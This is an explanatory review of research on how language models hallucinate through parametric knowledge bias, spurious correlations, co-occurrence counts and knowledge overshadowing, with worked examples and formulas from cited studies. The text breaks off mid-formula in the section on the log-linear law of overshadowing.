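# Parametric knowledge bias and spurious correlations as causes of language-model hallucination

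## What parametric knowledge, spurious correlations and shortcuts are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are fluent and mostly right, but some are false, and some contradict a document the user has just supplied. Researchers call either kind of answer a hallucination when it is fluent and stated as fact. Some hallucinations happen because the model never had the relevant fact. Others happen even though the right answer was in the prompt or in the text the model learned from, because a stronger association led the model to a different answer. If that association is a memorised fact, the cause is called parametric knowledge bias. If it is a statistical pattern that usually fits the answer but does not determine it, the cause is called a spurious correlation.

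### How training stores facts and patterns alike

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes each token's probability of coming next. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", for which a model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. No step in this procedure checks whether the answer is true.

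The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters: numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. In the first stage, pre-training, the training software runs the model over an enormous collection of text. At each position it compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and it adjusts the weights so that this token becomes more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pre-training minimises as

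L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p is the distribution of the training text, x is a piece of text from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. A probability of 0.6 for the true continuation costs about 0.5 (in natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6.

A model needs to learn facts to lower its training loss. It can give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" only if its weights encode the link between Paris and France. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, with no document in the prompt. Larger models are more prone to memorising training text, according to Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

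Learning any other regularity in the text also lowers the same cost. Suppose that most people in the training text whose surnames end in "-kov" are Russian. Then a higher probability for "Russian" after such a name lowers the cost, just as a higher probability for "Paris" does after "The capital of France is". The formula has no term for whether a statement is true or why two words go together. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, says that models absorb false statements in training along with true ones, without an explicit mechanism to tell them apart. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, go further and write that models internalise statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. That contrast is probably too strong, because the weights encode "Paris" as a statistical association too. The difference lies outside the model, where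 the words "capital of France" determine the answer but a surname does not determine a person's nationality.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to the text

Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or has no basis in it, such as when a model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. In one of their examples, the supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

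The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination cause some confusion because later writers changed the meaning of "extrinsic". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source text and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it, so an extrinsic hallucination in their sense may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses it for output that is factually incorrect. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, treats this pair as overlapping with "factuality" and "faithfulness", which describes usage fairly, but the latter pair is safer to use.

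The two kinds can come apart completely. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by the question where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world, yet it contradicts the passage. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on what the answer was supposed to be true of, and Liu and colleagues want every test to fix this in advance. Their definition has three parts:

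- a reference world, which holds what is true for the purpose of the task;
- a view function, which selects the part of that world relevant to the input;
- a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when two of them disagree.

A model hallucinates if at least one claim in its output is false under the reference world and the conflict policy. When the model summarizes an article, the policy is that the article overrides everything else. When it answers a closed-book question, which it must do without search, documents or other help from the prompt, its claims are judged against the real world.

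Without a conflict policy, nobody can say that a model was wrong to prefer its parametric knowledge to a document. Reading itself has become a smaller problem. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on this definition, tested a dozen frontier and open models in artificial environments whose facts were fully specified. The frontier models reported what they directly observed almost perfectly, but they still made errors about what they had observed earlier and what would happen next.

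### A memorised fact against the supplied text

Ji and colleagues list "parametric knowledge bias" among the causes of hallucination and describe it as a model favouring its parametric knowledge over the input. In an invented example, a model's training text contains several thousand passages in which Ilse Brandt is the finance minister of a country called Varenia. Brandt resigns after training ends. A user then pastes in a news article about Brandt stepping down on Monday and Marek Olin taking over the ministry on Tuesday, and asks who the finance minister is.

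Two influences now act on the probability of the next token. The words "finance minister" and "Varenia" raise the probability of "Brandt", because thousands of training passages linked them to that name. The article raises the probability of "Olin", but this link exists only in the prompt, where the model has to infer it from a couple of sentences. The article also mentions Brandt, which can make the wrong answer more likely. If the first influence is stronger, the model outputs "Ilse Brandt", which is unfaithful to the article and out of date.

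In this case, the model had the right name in its context, and the fact it recalled was correct when the training text was written. Relying on recall is not always a mistake. If the user had pasted in a ten-year-old article and asked who holds the office today, parametric knowledge might have been the better source. Parametric knowledge bias is the tendency to answer from parametric knowledge when the context or the question calls for something else.

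### A pattern across many facts

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, define a spurious correlation as one in which two variables appear related, but only by coincidence or because a third variable influences both. For example, surnames and nationalities are correlated in text because family history affects both what people are called and where they live, but a surname does not determine nationality.

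Suppose there is a Uruguayan marine biologist named Irina Belkov, and only one short page in a model's training text gives her nationality. Tens of thousands of other pages are about people with similar surnames, most of whom are Russian. When asked for Belkov's nationality, the model may answer "Russian", even though no passage in the training text links her to Russia. In that case, the pattern it learned from other people has outweighed the one page about her.

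It is tempting to call this a defect of learning, but on average the pattern helps. Wang and colleagues built artificial biographies in which they could set its strength. With probability ρ a person's surname determined an attribute such as the birth city; otherwise they drew the attribute at random from all the possible values. If there are K values, guessing from the surname is right with probability

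ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

For ρ = 0.9 and K = 50 this comes to 0.902. A model that has no record of a person does far better using the surname than guessing blindly, which would be right one time in fifty. For the remaining tenth, the Belkovs, the same rule gives a wrong answer with nothing to mark it as a guess.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, in kernel regression on data with two labels, methods that generalise well to new cases inevitably rely on such correlations. A method that merely stores its training examples avoids the error but hardly generalises at all. Kernel regression is much simpler than a language model, so the proof does not carry over directly, but it makes it doubtful that training could remove a model's reliance on these correlations without affecting its other abilities.

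### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that a model builds on a spurious correlation in the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use.

The simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shape instead of the shape itself.

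The training data did not determine which rule the network should learn. At least three rules fit the pictures: one based on shape, one based on position, and one based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data. Only pictures that break the link between position and shape can expose the position rule. Shape seems the obvious rule to people, but nothing in the training pictures favours it. Geirhos and colleagues do not expect more data alone to solve the problem, because many such links occur naturally and persist in datasets of any size. For example, cows do mostly stand on grass, and image classifiers have failed to recognise cows on a beach.

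Belkov, like the cow on the beach, is an exception to the usual link. The surname rule works in typical cases but fails in exceptions like this one, so a test made up of typical people would not reveal the problem.

In research on language models, "shortcut" has a wider and a narrower use. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) uses it for any reliance on superficial features of the input, such as treating the word "not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. Its evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than a billion parameters, which are small by later standards. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the narrower term "knowledge shortcut" for cases where a model memorises noisy co-occurrences of tokens without regard to the underlying truth. *KSHSeek* (2025), which studies how to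 detect and reduce the resulting errors, notes that not all factual hallucinations come from knowledge shortcuts.

### How the two causes differ

In both invented cases, the model followed a strong learned association instead of the evidence that should have decided the answer, and some recent research treats the two as a single mechanism. The associations differ in kind: "Brandt" is a memorised fact about one office, while "Russian" is a pattern across many people and was never a fact about Belkov.

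One way to tell them apart would be to ask the same question about someone who does not exist. If the model also outputs "Russian" for a made-up chemist with a surname ending in "-kov", the answer must come from the pattern, because there is no stored fact to recall. This test would not reproduce the Brandt error, which depends on one particular record. A model trained after the resignation might not make that error. For Belkov, there may be no record to correct, because the training text included the right nationality from the start.

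The two causes of hallucination, parametric knowledge bias and spurious correlations, do not correspond one-to-one with its two kinds, unfaithful answers and false ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a news item about a Dr. Kim who has published a paper on quantum computing. The summary begins "Dr. Kim from South Korea", although the item does not mention a country. A spurious correlation between name and nationality has caused a faithfulness error, and it would still be an error if Dr. Kim were South Korean.

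### Their place among other causes

Many hallucinations have neither cause. The simplest other cause is a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not stored one can only guess, and the usual scoring of models rewards guessing. Their analysis gives a rough lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

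Errors in the training data are another source. A model may repeat the false claim, common on the web, that Edison alone invented the light bulb, because it accurately learned that claim from its training data. A model may also be badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens that hide individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counted correctly.

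The surveys seem to disagree about how the random choice of tokens causes errors. A setting called temperature, T, controls the randomness by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Huang and colleagues blame high temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Lamba and colleagues blame low temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest token even if it is wrong. They can both be right, about different errors. Suppose that a model gives "Russian" a probability of 0.6, "Uruguayan" 0.3 and a third nationality 0.1. At T = 0.5 the probability of "Russian" rises to 0.78, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.47. "Uruguayan" stays in second place because temperature never changes the order of the candidates. Lowering the temperature therefore makes stray errors less likely, but makes errors that come from a strong association more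 likely.

The surveys also differ in how they classify the two causes. Ji and colleagues put parametric knowledge bias under training and inference, along with wrong correlations that a model learns between parts of its training data. Huang and colleagues sort causes by data, training and inference, and put the Dr. Kim case under data, as a societal bias. Lamba and colleagues use the same three stages, also treat biased associations as a data problem, and place the neglect of supplied text under inference. Their survey is the most recent of these, but it covers only 30 of 157 candidate works, and 58 of the others were excluded because the full text was unavailable. Cossio instead sorts causes by data, model and prompt, and lists knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent fact suppresses a rarer one, as a fault of the model.

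These two causes do not fit neatly into a classification by stage. The association enters with the data, training fixes it in the weights, and it causes errors when the model answers. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge more generally that hallucinations rarely have one isolated cause.

The label still matters because people use it to choose a remedy. Pesaranghader and Li recommend supplying current documents for errors that stem from outdated training data, and they consider retraining the model inefficient. That is good advice when the model lacks a fact, but in the Varenian case the user had already supplied the current document and the model still answered "Brandt".

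## How words that appear together in training text become false facts

The simplest association a model can learn is that two words often appear in the same passages, even if no sentence states how they are related. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, use "co-occurrence bias" to mean a model's preference for words that often appear with the subject of a question over the correct answer. Researchers with access to the training text can count how often two words share a passage, so this is one of the few spurious correlations they can compare directly with a model's mistakes.

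### From counts to a wrong answer

In slides about the paper, Kang and Choi imagine a model that gives "Hillary" as the name of Barack Obama's wife. Some small invented counts show how that could happen. Suppose that 1,000 documents in the training text mention Obama. Of these, 240 also contain "Hillary", mostly in reports about elections and the State Department, and 150 contain "Michelle". The share of a subject's documents that also contain a given object (the candidate answer) is

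P(o | s) = c(s, o) / c(s),

where c(s) is the number of documents with the subject and c(s, o) is the number with both. This comes to 0.24 for "Hillary" and 0.15 for "Michelle". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) applies the same formula to the published training data of OLMo 3, an open model, and also counts each document only once, however often the words recur in it.

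The formula leaves out the relation, such as "wife". If 100 of the Obama documents also contain "wife", and 80 of those contain "Michelle" while 25 contain "Hillary", then counting only those 100 documents raises the share for "Michelle" to 0.80 and hardly changes the share for "Hillary".

A language model does not look up either share, but a toy model that mixes the two can show where the error begins. It gives weight w to the share that takes account of "wife" and 1 − w to the share that ignores it. "Michelle" then scores 0.15 + 0.65w and "Hillary" scores 0.24 + 0.01w, so the wrong name wins only if w is below about 0.14. A model would have to give "wife" almost no weight to get such a famous marriage wrong, which is probably why the example is only hypothetical. For an obscure person, perhaps only one or two documents mention the marriage, so the model has much less from which to learn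 what "wife" adds. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the general case, in which frequencies in the training text act as a prior, and a "shortcut key" is a candidate that this prior favours even though the prompt supports another.

Raw counts can favor a name just because it is common everywhere. Suppose "Hillary" appears in 24% of documents that mention Obama and in 2% of all documents, while "Michelle" appears in 15% and 1%. "Hillary" has the higher raw count, but it is only 12 times as common in Obama documents as in documents generally, while "Michelle" is 15 times as common. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information. Two studies of the same model may therefore disagree about which name is more strongly associated with Obama if one uses raw counts and the other uses this ratio.

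### How often errors follow the counts

Kang and Choi tested three versions of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. All four models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset of 800 gigabytes of text. The questions came from LAMA, a collection of facts such as "Canada, capital, Ottawa" that covers 41 relations. A template turns each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Canada is", and the model scores a point if it ranks the correct word first among the allowed candidates. Kang and Choi measured how often two words co-occur by counting the documents that contain both, so even words at opposite ends of a long document count.

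All four models did worse on facts whose answer appeared in a smaller share of the subject's documents. For example, GPT-J gave Yutaka Abe's place of death as Tokyo, which appears with Abe in 43 documents, instead of Kyoto, which appears with him in 14. It also gave the owner of Bell Labs as Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. The table groups GPT-J's errors by how common the right answer was in the subject's documents.

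| Share of documents with the right answer (mean) | Share of documents with GPT-J's wrong answer (mean) | Errors in which the wrong answer co-occurred more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |
| All errors: 0.46 | 0.35 | 38% |

Part of the rise from 0% to 95% is arithmetic. When the right answer appears in every document about the subject, no wrong answer can co-occur more often, and when it appears in only one in a hundred, almost any wrong answer connected to the subject will. The middle column is better evidence. Even where the right answer was very rare, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared on average in about a quarter of the subject's documents, so it seldom gave any answer, right or wrong, that was rare in those documents. But across all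 errors, the wrong answer co-occurred more often than the right one in only 38% of cases, so most of GPT-J's mistakes on this test need some other explanation.

Kang and Choi also ranked the candidates by how many documents contained both the candidate and the subject. They ignored the relation, except that they allowed only words that were a correct answer to some question of the same type. This ranking got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did.

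Larger models answered more questions correctly, but rare pairs remained harder at every size. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the Pile as a stand-in for training data that OpenAI has not released. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also raised accuracy, but facts that were rare in the Pile remained harder even when they were in the fine-tuning set. Leaving the most common pairs out of the fine-tuning set helped only with rare facts that were in it.

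*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a more exact account of what size does, based on 38 models and questions about scholarly references. The quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve in

a log N + b log f + c,

where N is the number of parameters, f is how much of the training text concerns the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. At the bottom of the curve models fabricate references from a template, and at the top recall stops improving. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it. Size and frequency can therefore stand in for each other: a larger model recalls facts that a smaller one had seen too rarely, and the difficulty moves to facts that are rarer still. Kang and Choi were right that growth does not abolish the pattern, but it can fix any particular error.

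### Whether the counts cause the answers

We would expect accuracy to rise with frequency even in a model that learned its facts properly. "Paris" and "France" appear together in many documents partly because many documents mention that Paris is the capital. More mentions give a model more chances to learn the fact, and they also raise the co-occurrence count. Lower accuracy on rare pairs therefore cannot show that a model uses co-occurrence in place of the fact. To show that, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's answer changes as well.

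Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, changed the prompt. They studied BERT and its relatives, an older kind of language model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. One of their sentences covers the birth, death and career of Columbus, with the date of death blanked out. They separated three kinds of words that might help to fill the blank:

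- knowledge-dependent words, which together determine the answer in a database of facts (here "Columbus" and "died");
- positionally close words, which stand next to the blank ("died" and "was");
- highly co-occurring words, which have the highest ratio of the kind computed above for "Michelle" ("Columbus" and "explorer").

They then hid one group at a time and measured how far the right answer fell in the model's ranking. The dependence on a group is the average of

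1/(rank with the words visible) − 1/(rank with the words hidden),

where 1/rank counts as zero below the hundredth place. If hiding "Columbus" and "died" moves the right date from first place to fourth, the difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

In about 4.8 million test items from Wikipedia, the close words mattered most. For the larger BERT model, the averages were 0.41 for close words, 0.18 for co-occurring words and 0.16 for knowledge-dependent words, against 0.10 for words chosen at random. The order was the same in all eight models for which Li and colleagues list these averages. They conclude that the models rely on the wrong associations, but the averages only partly support this. The words beside a blank also show what kind of word fits there (after "died", often a date or a place), so any competent reader would depend on them. The gap between co-occurring and knowledge-dependent words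 is small in BERT, though wider in some of the other models, and the two groups overlap heavily, with "Columbus" appearing in both.

Li and colleagues also asked about the same facts in several new wordings and checked whether the answers were right and consistent. The answers were better for facts where a model had depended on the knowledge-dependent words. Dependence on close words went with worse answers, but with better reconstruction of the original Wikipedia sentences. Dependence on co-occurring words made little difference. One model restored a missing place name in a sentence about the hamlet of Drayton almost entirely from the neighbouring words, then failed when asked directly where Drayton was.

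Hiding words in a prompt shows which words a model uses, but not how the counts in its training text shaped it. The direct test would be to alter the counts and train the model again. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, considered this too expensive and estimated the result from existing models instead. They compared each subject's most frequent companion with its second most frequent. For the web browser Safari, these were Apple, with 269 shared sentences, and Google, with 256. If X is whether an object is the subject's most frequent companion and Y is whether the model outputs it, the effect of setting X by intervention is

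P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over z,

where Z is the size of the co-occurrence count, sorted into five ranges. Averaging over Z keeps the effect of being first from mixing with the effect of being frequent.

Elazar and colleagues also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", prompts that change the relation but call for the same type of answer. For example, they paired "Safari is a product of" with "Safari was sold to". A model that follows co-occurrence rather than the relation will give the same answer to both. They also asked a model for a country of which Paris is *not* the capital, and it answered "France".

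If an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, this raised the chance that BERT output it by 18.5 percentage points. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 retrained copies of BERT, with little variation. Untrained networks and a simulated model that always answered correctly showed almost no effect. RoBERTa, a closely related model retrained on the same text, showed an effect of only 5.8 points. It tended instead to output the object that appeared most often with the sentence's wording, whatever the subject (an effect of 16.6 points). It is not clear why such similar models learned different shortcuts. In RoBERTa, the effect of how often objects appeared with the subject levelled off after about 20 passes through the training text, while the effect of having seen the exact sentence began to grow only after 30.

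The effect also varies widely around the average, depending on the relation. In the 25 copies of BERT, it was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals but 1.9 for places of birth and practically zero for occupations. Elazar and colleagues open their paper by asking whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appeared most often near his name in its training text, but they found little of this effect for birthplaces.

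These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influences both the counts and the answers, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. How plainly the text states a fact, for example, could affect both. Elazar and colleagues accept, as Wang and colleagues do, that an association is useful for guessing a fact that was not in the model's training data. They treat reliance on co-occurrence as a failure because all their facts come from Wikipedia, which was in the models' training data, but they concede that the models may not have retained every fact.

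*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studied how facts transfer between languages by training English models further on Persian text with the sentences about certain subjects removed. In another version, neutral sentences that kept the subject's name replaced the removed ones. For relations such as occupation and languages spoken, removal lowered accuracy by only 4 to 20 points, and 40 to 48% of the answers were still right. Those answers cannot have come from Persian sentences about the subject, so the models may have carried the facts over from English or guessed from what is typical. The same method could test co-occurrence bias directly by removing only the documents in which a subject appears with the word or name that misleads the model.

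### Repeating a fact and using it

A model can give the right answer after learning little more than that certain words go together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) distinguished this from learning the fact itself by using 40 invented facts, including that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma, two families of open models, on one of two texts. The first, called Narrative, states each fact directly in ten wordings. The second, called Referencing, never states the fact in a single sentence. For example, it might label Copperton green and two other cities red and blue, then add that the capital of Andoria is green. All three cities appear equally often with Andoria, so a model must work out the connection to predict the text.

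Zhang and colleagues compared the probability the models gave "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After Narrative training, the two were almost equal. The models had learned to predict "Copperton" near "Andoria" and "capital", with or without "not". After Referencing training, adding "not" changed the probability.

Simple questions would not have exposed this, because the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, answered all of them correctly after either kind of training. On questions that required two facts at once, such as "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?", it scored 39% after Narrative training and 93% after Referencing training. On multiple-choice questions about single facts, it scored 58% and 99%. The 70-billion-parameter version did no better after Narrative training, scoring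 35% on the two-fact questions and 43% on the multiple-choice questions.

The two kinds of knowledge were also in different parts of the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Zhang and colleagues undid the fine-tuning one layer after another and watched which abilities disappeared. After Narrative training, answering simple questions depended on the middle layers, while the harder tasks always depended on the lowest third. When they reset the upper two thirds after Narrative training and then trained the model again, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58% to 71%, so the easy solution may have been blocking the better one. The location is only a tendency, though, because training only the lowest third brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those layers then learned the co-occurrence instead.

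The contrast is probably sharper in this experiment than in ordinary training. Referencing text gives a model practice in picking one item out of several, which multiple-choice tests also require. With real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the gain on questions that combine several facts was smaller, from 61% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues also studied only fine-tuning, and a common fact appears in far more than ten wordings during pre-training.

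A model can link words even if they never appear in the same sentence. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on text about invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group lived in the same city, but the text gave the language of only a fifth of them, and the models had to supply the language of the others. When the pairing was real, such as Paris with French, the models ranked the right language first almost every time. When it was arbitrary, such as a country with a programming language, they usually still applied it to the others, inferring, for example, that Raul codes in Java because of where he lives. Four examples per group were enough. The exception was Qwen2, which did no better than chance when the researchers paired real cities with the wrong languages, presumably because it already knew the right ones.

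Nothing in the training text distinguished the sound inference from the baseless one. For a very small network, Huang, Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that training favours weights that reuse one pattern for many people over weights that store each person's details separately, and that this holds whether or not the pattern has a cause. The same process produces the false statement about Raul and the correct guess that a Parisian speaks French.

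### Famous names among the wrong answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined wrong answers from later models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The closed-book questions asked who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured the fame of a person or place by the number of languages with a Wikipedia page about it, and they counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia because the models' training data were not available.

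In about 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the subject, the wrong answer was more famous than the right one. In 20 to 40%, it co-occurred with the film, song or player more often than the right answer did. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that errors tend towards popular answers, but a wrong answer chosen without regard to fame would also be more famous than the right one about half the time. The medians help to show where errors did tend towards popular answers. ChatGPT's wrong directors were much less famous than the right ones (5 pages against 21), its wrong performers were slightly more famous (39 against 31.5), and its wrong birthplaces were far more famous (186 against 75). Only 13% of the wrong birthplaces were distinct, so the model often repeated the same cities.

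ChatGPT was also least accurate on birthplaces, with 35% of its answers right, compared with 94% for directors. Models seem to favour famous answers mainly when they have little other information to use. Results from the open models are consistent with this. Their wrong answers co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the right ones did in only 5 to 16% of errors about films and songs, but in 33 to 47% of errors about birthplaces.

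Ni and colleagues stress that their findings are correlational. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. Its test, PopMCQ, keeps a multiple-choice question and its right answer fixed and varies the fame of the wrong options, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models picked well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. In one case DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model from 2024, chose Marguerite of Valois, who has about three times the page views of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. This is stronger evidence that fame itself causes errors, though the more famous wrong options may also be more plausible in other ways.

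At least for films and songs, the wrong answers that models give most confidently tend to be those that co-occur most with the subject of the question. Yet Ni and colleagues found that co-occurrence is a better sign of truth than of error. They classified answers as right or wrong using only a threshold on how many Wikipedia documents mention both the answer and the subject. This method was correct for 88% of answers about films and 87% of those about songs, compared with 82% and 81% for the models' own probabilities. For players' birthplaces it was correct only 62% of the time, because usually only a few documents mention both the player and the home town.

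## How frequent knowledge overrides a rarer detail

Kang and Choi compared two candidate answers to the same question. A frequent fact can also displace the answer to a different question that shares most of its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B, an early version of OLMo, for outstanding female AI scientists. The model named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers, a different team from the one behind the Copperton experiment, call the cause knowledge overshadowing: one condition in the prompt ("AI scientist") determines the answer, and another ("female") has almost no effect. They write this as

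p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A),

where y is the answer, A is the condition that prevails and B is the one that the model ignores. They call the resulting error an amalgamated hallucination, because it combines parts of true statements into a false one. Training a model on nothing but true sentences would therefore not prevent it.

OLMo's training text, Dolma, is public, so Zhang and colleagues could count how often each combination of conditions appears in it. When asked to list male nurses, OLMo included several footballers and a woman. Male nurses had 5,124 mentions, compared with 112,177 for the more frequent combination. When asked who was *not* the physicist known for relativity, OLMo answered Einstein, though the counts were much closer, at 11,365 and 7,265. The example of female AI scientists is the weakest evidence because the counts were 431 and 0, so the model may have lacked the knowledge.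 The nurse example is better evidence because a topic with 5,124 mentions is hardly obscure. It fits the researchers' later argument that models get facts wrong because stronger competing knowledge overrides them, and not just because the facts are rare. But five hand-picked prompts cannot show how the error rate depends on the counts.

### Measuring the effect

To measure how frequent knowledge overrides a rarer detail, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, considered two sets of statements. The popular set has m statements, each containing the shared words X, the distinguishing words x_a and the answer Y_a. The rarer set has n statements, each containing the same X but with x_b and Y_b instead. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers Y_a to a prompt containing X and x_b.

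One group of their training examples asks "Where was this event location?" about five different events, and the answer is always "Dubai". A sixth example asks the same about a company called Majorette moving its headquarters, and the answer is "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" for Majorette as well has dropped the rarer detail. Zhang and colleagues define three quantities:

- relative popularity, P = m/n, which is 5 in this group;
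- relative length, L = (len(X) + len(x_b)) / len(x_b), which compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes it, counted in tokens;
- the relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR, where HR is how often the model answers Y_a to the rarer questions and RR is how often it answers Y_a to the popular ones.

Dividing by RR accounts for models that have not properly learned even the popular answer. If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the popular questions and 36% of the rarer ones, R is 0.4. A model that ignored the distinguishing words completely would answer "Dubai" equally often to both kinds of question, and R would be 1.

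The paper's example for length is the unfinished sentence "A famous singer in North Korea is". It shares every word except "singer" with sentences about other famous North Koreans, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. In the paper's illustration, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly completes the sentence with the singer Hyon Song-wol. When eleven words describing the country are inserted, L rises to 18 and the same model completes it with Kim Jong Un. A model with 13 billion parameters gives his name even without the extra words.

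### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues found that the relative hallucination rate grew in proportion to the logarithm of each of three variables:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

S is the number of parameters in the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under the first formula, going from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as much to the rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

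The researchers trained ten models from scratch, ranging from Pythia with 160 million parameters to Llama with 13 billion. The training text was random strings of tokens, so nothing the models had learned elsewhere could interfere. The researchers varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1, holding each at 5 when it was not being varied. In their plots, R rises from roughly 20% to 60% as either P or L increases, and from roughly 20% to 40% between the smallest and largest models. The researchers do not give values for the fitted constants.

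They then used the law to predict what would happen when they fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and proverbs with altered endings. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, so if the actual rate was 40%, the prediction would typically be about 37% or 43%.

The accuracy of these predictions is less impressive than it sounds. In the plots against model size, the rates are about 15% to 35% for questions about places and about 35% to 60% for negation. The models cover the same range of sizes, and P and L are supposed to be 5 in both tasks, so a single line cannot pass close to both sets of points. Zhang and colleagues presumably adjusted the line's height for each task and kept only its slope, but they do not explain this. For arithmetic, the rates are between about 30%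 and 45%, so even a constant guess of 37% would be off by only about a tenth on average. The fine-tuning data were also small. Each task had ten groups for each ratio, with one rare statement per group, so each measured rate depends on ten rare statements, averaged over five runs.

Their explanation for the law is over-generalisation: the better a model generalises from the popular statements, the more readily it applies their answer where it does not belong. The 2024 experiments offer some direct support. Hallucination rates rose along with a measure of how far different training examples push the weights in the same direction, which is a sign of good generalisation. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's error on new popular statements:

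error on new statements ≲ error on training statements + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

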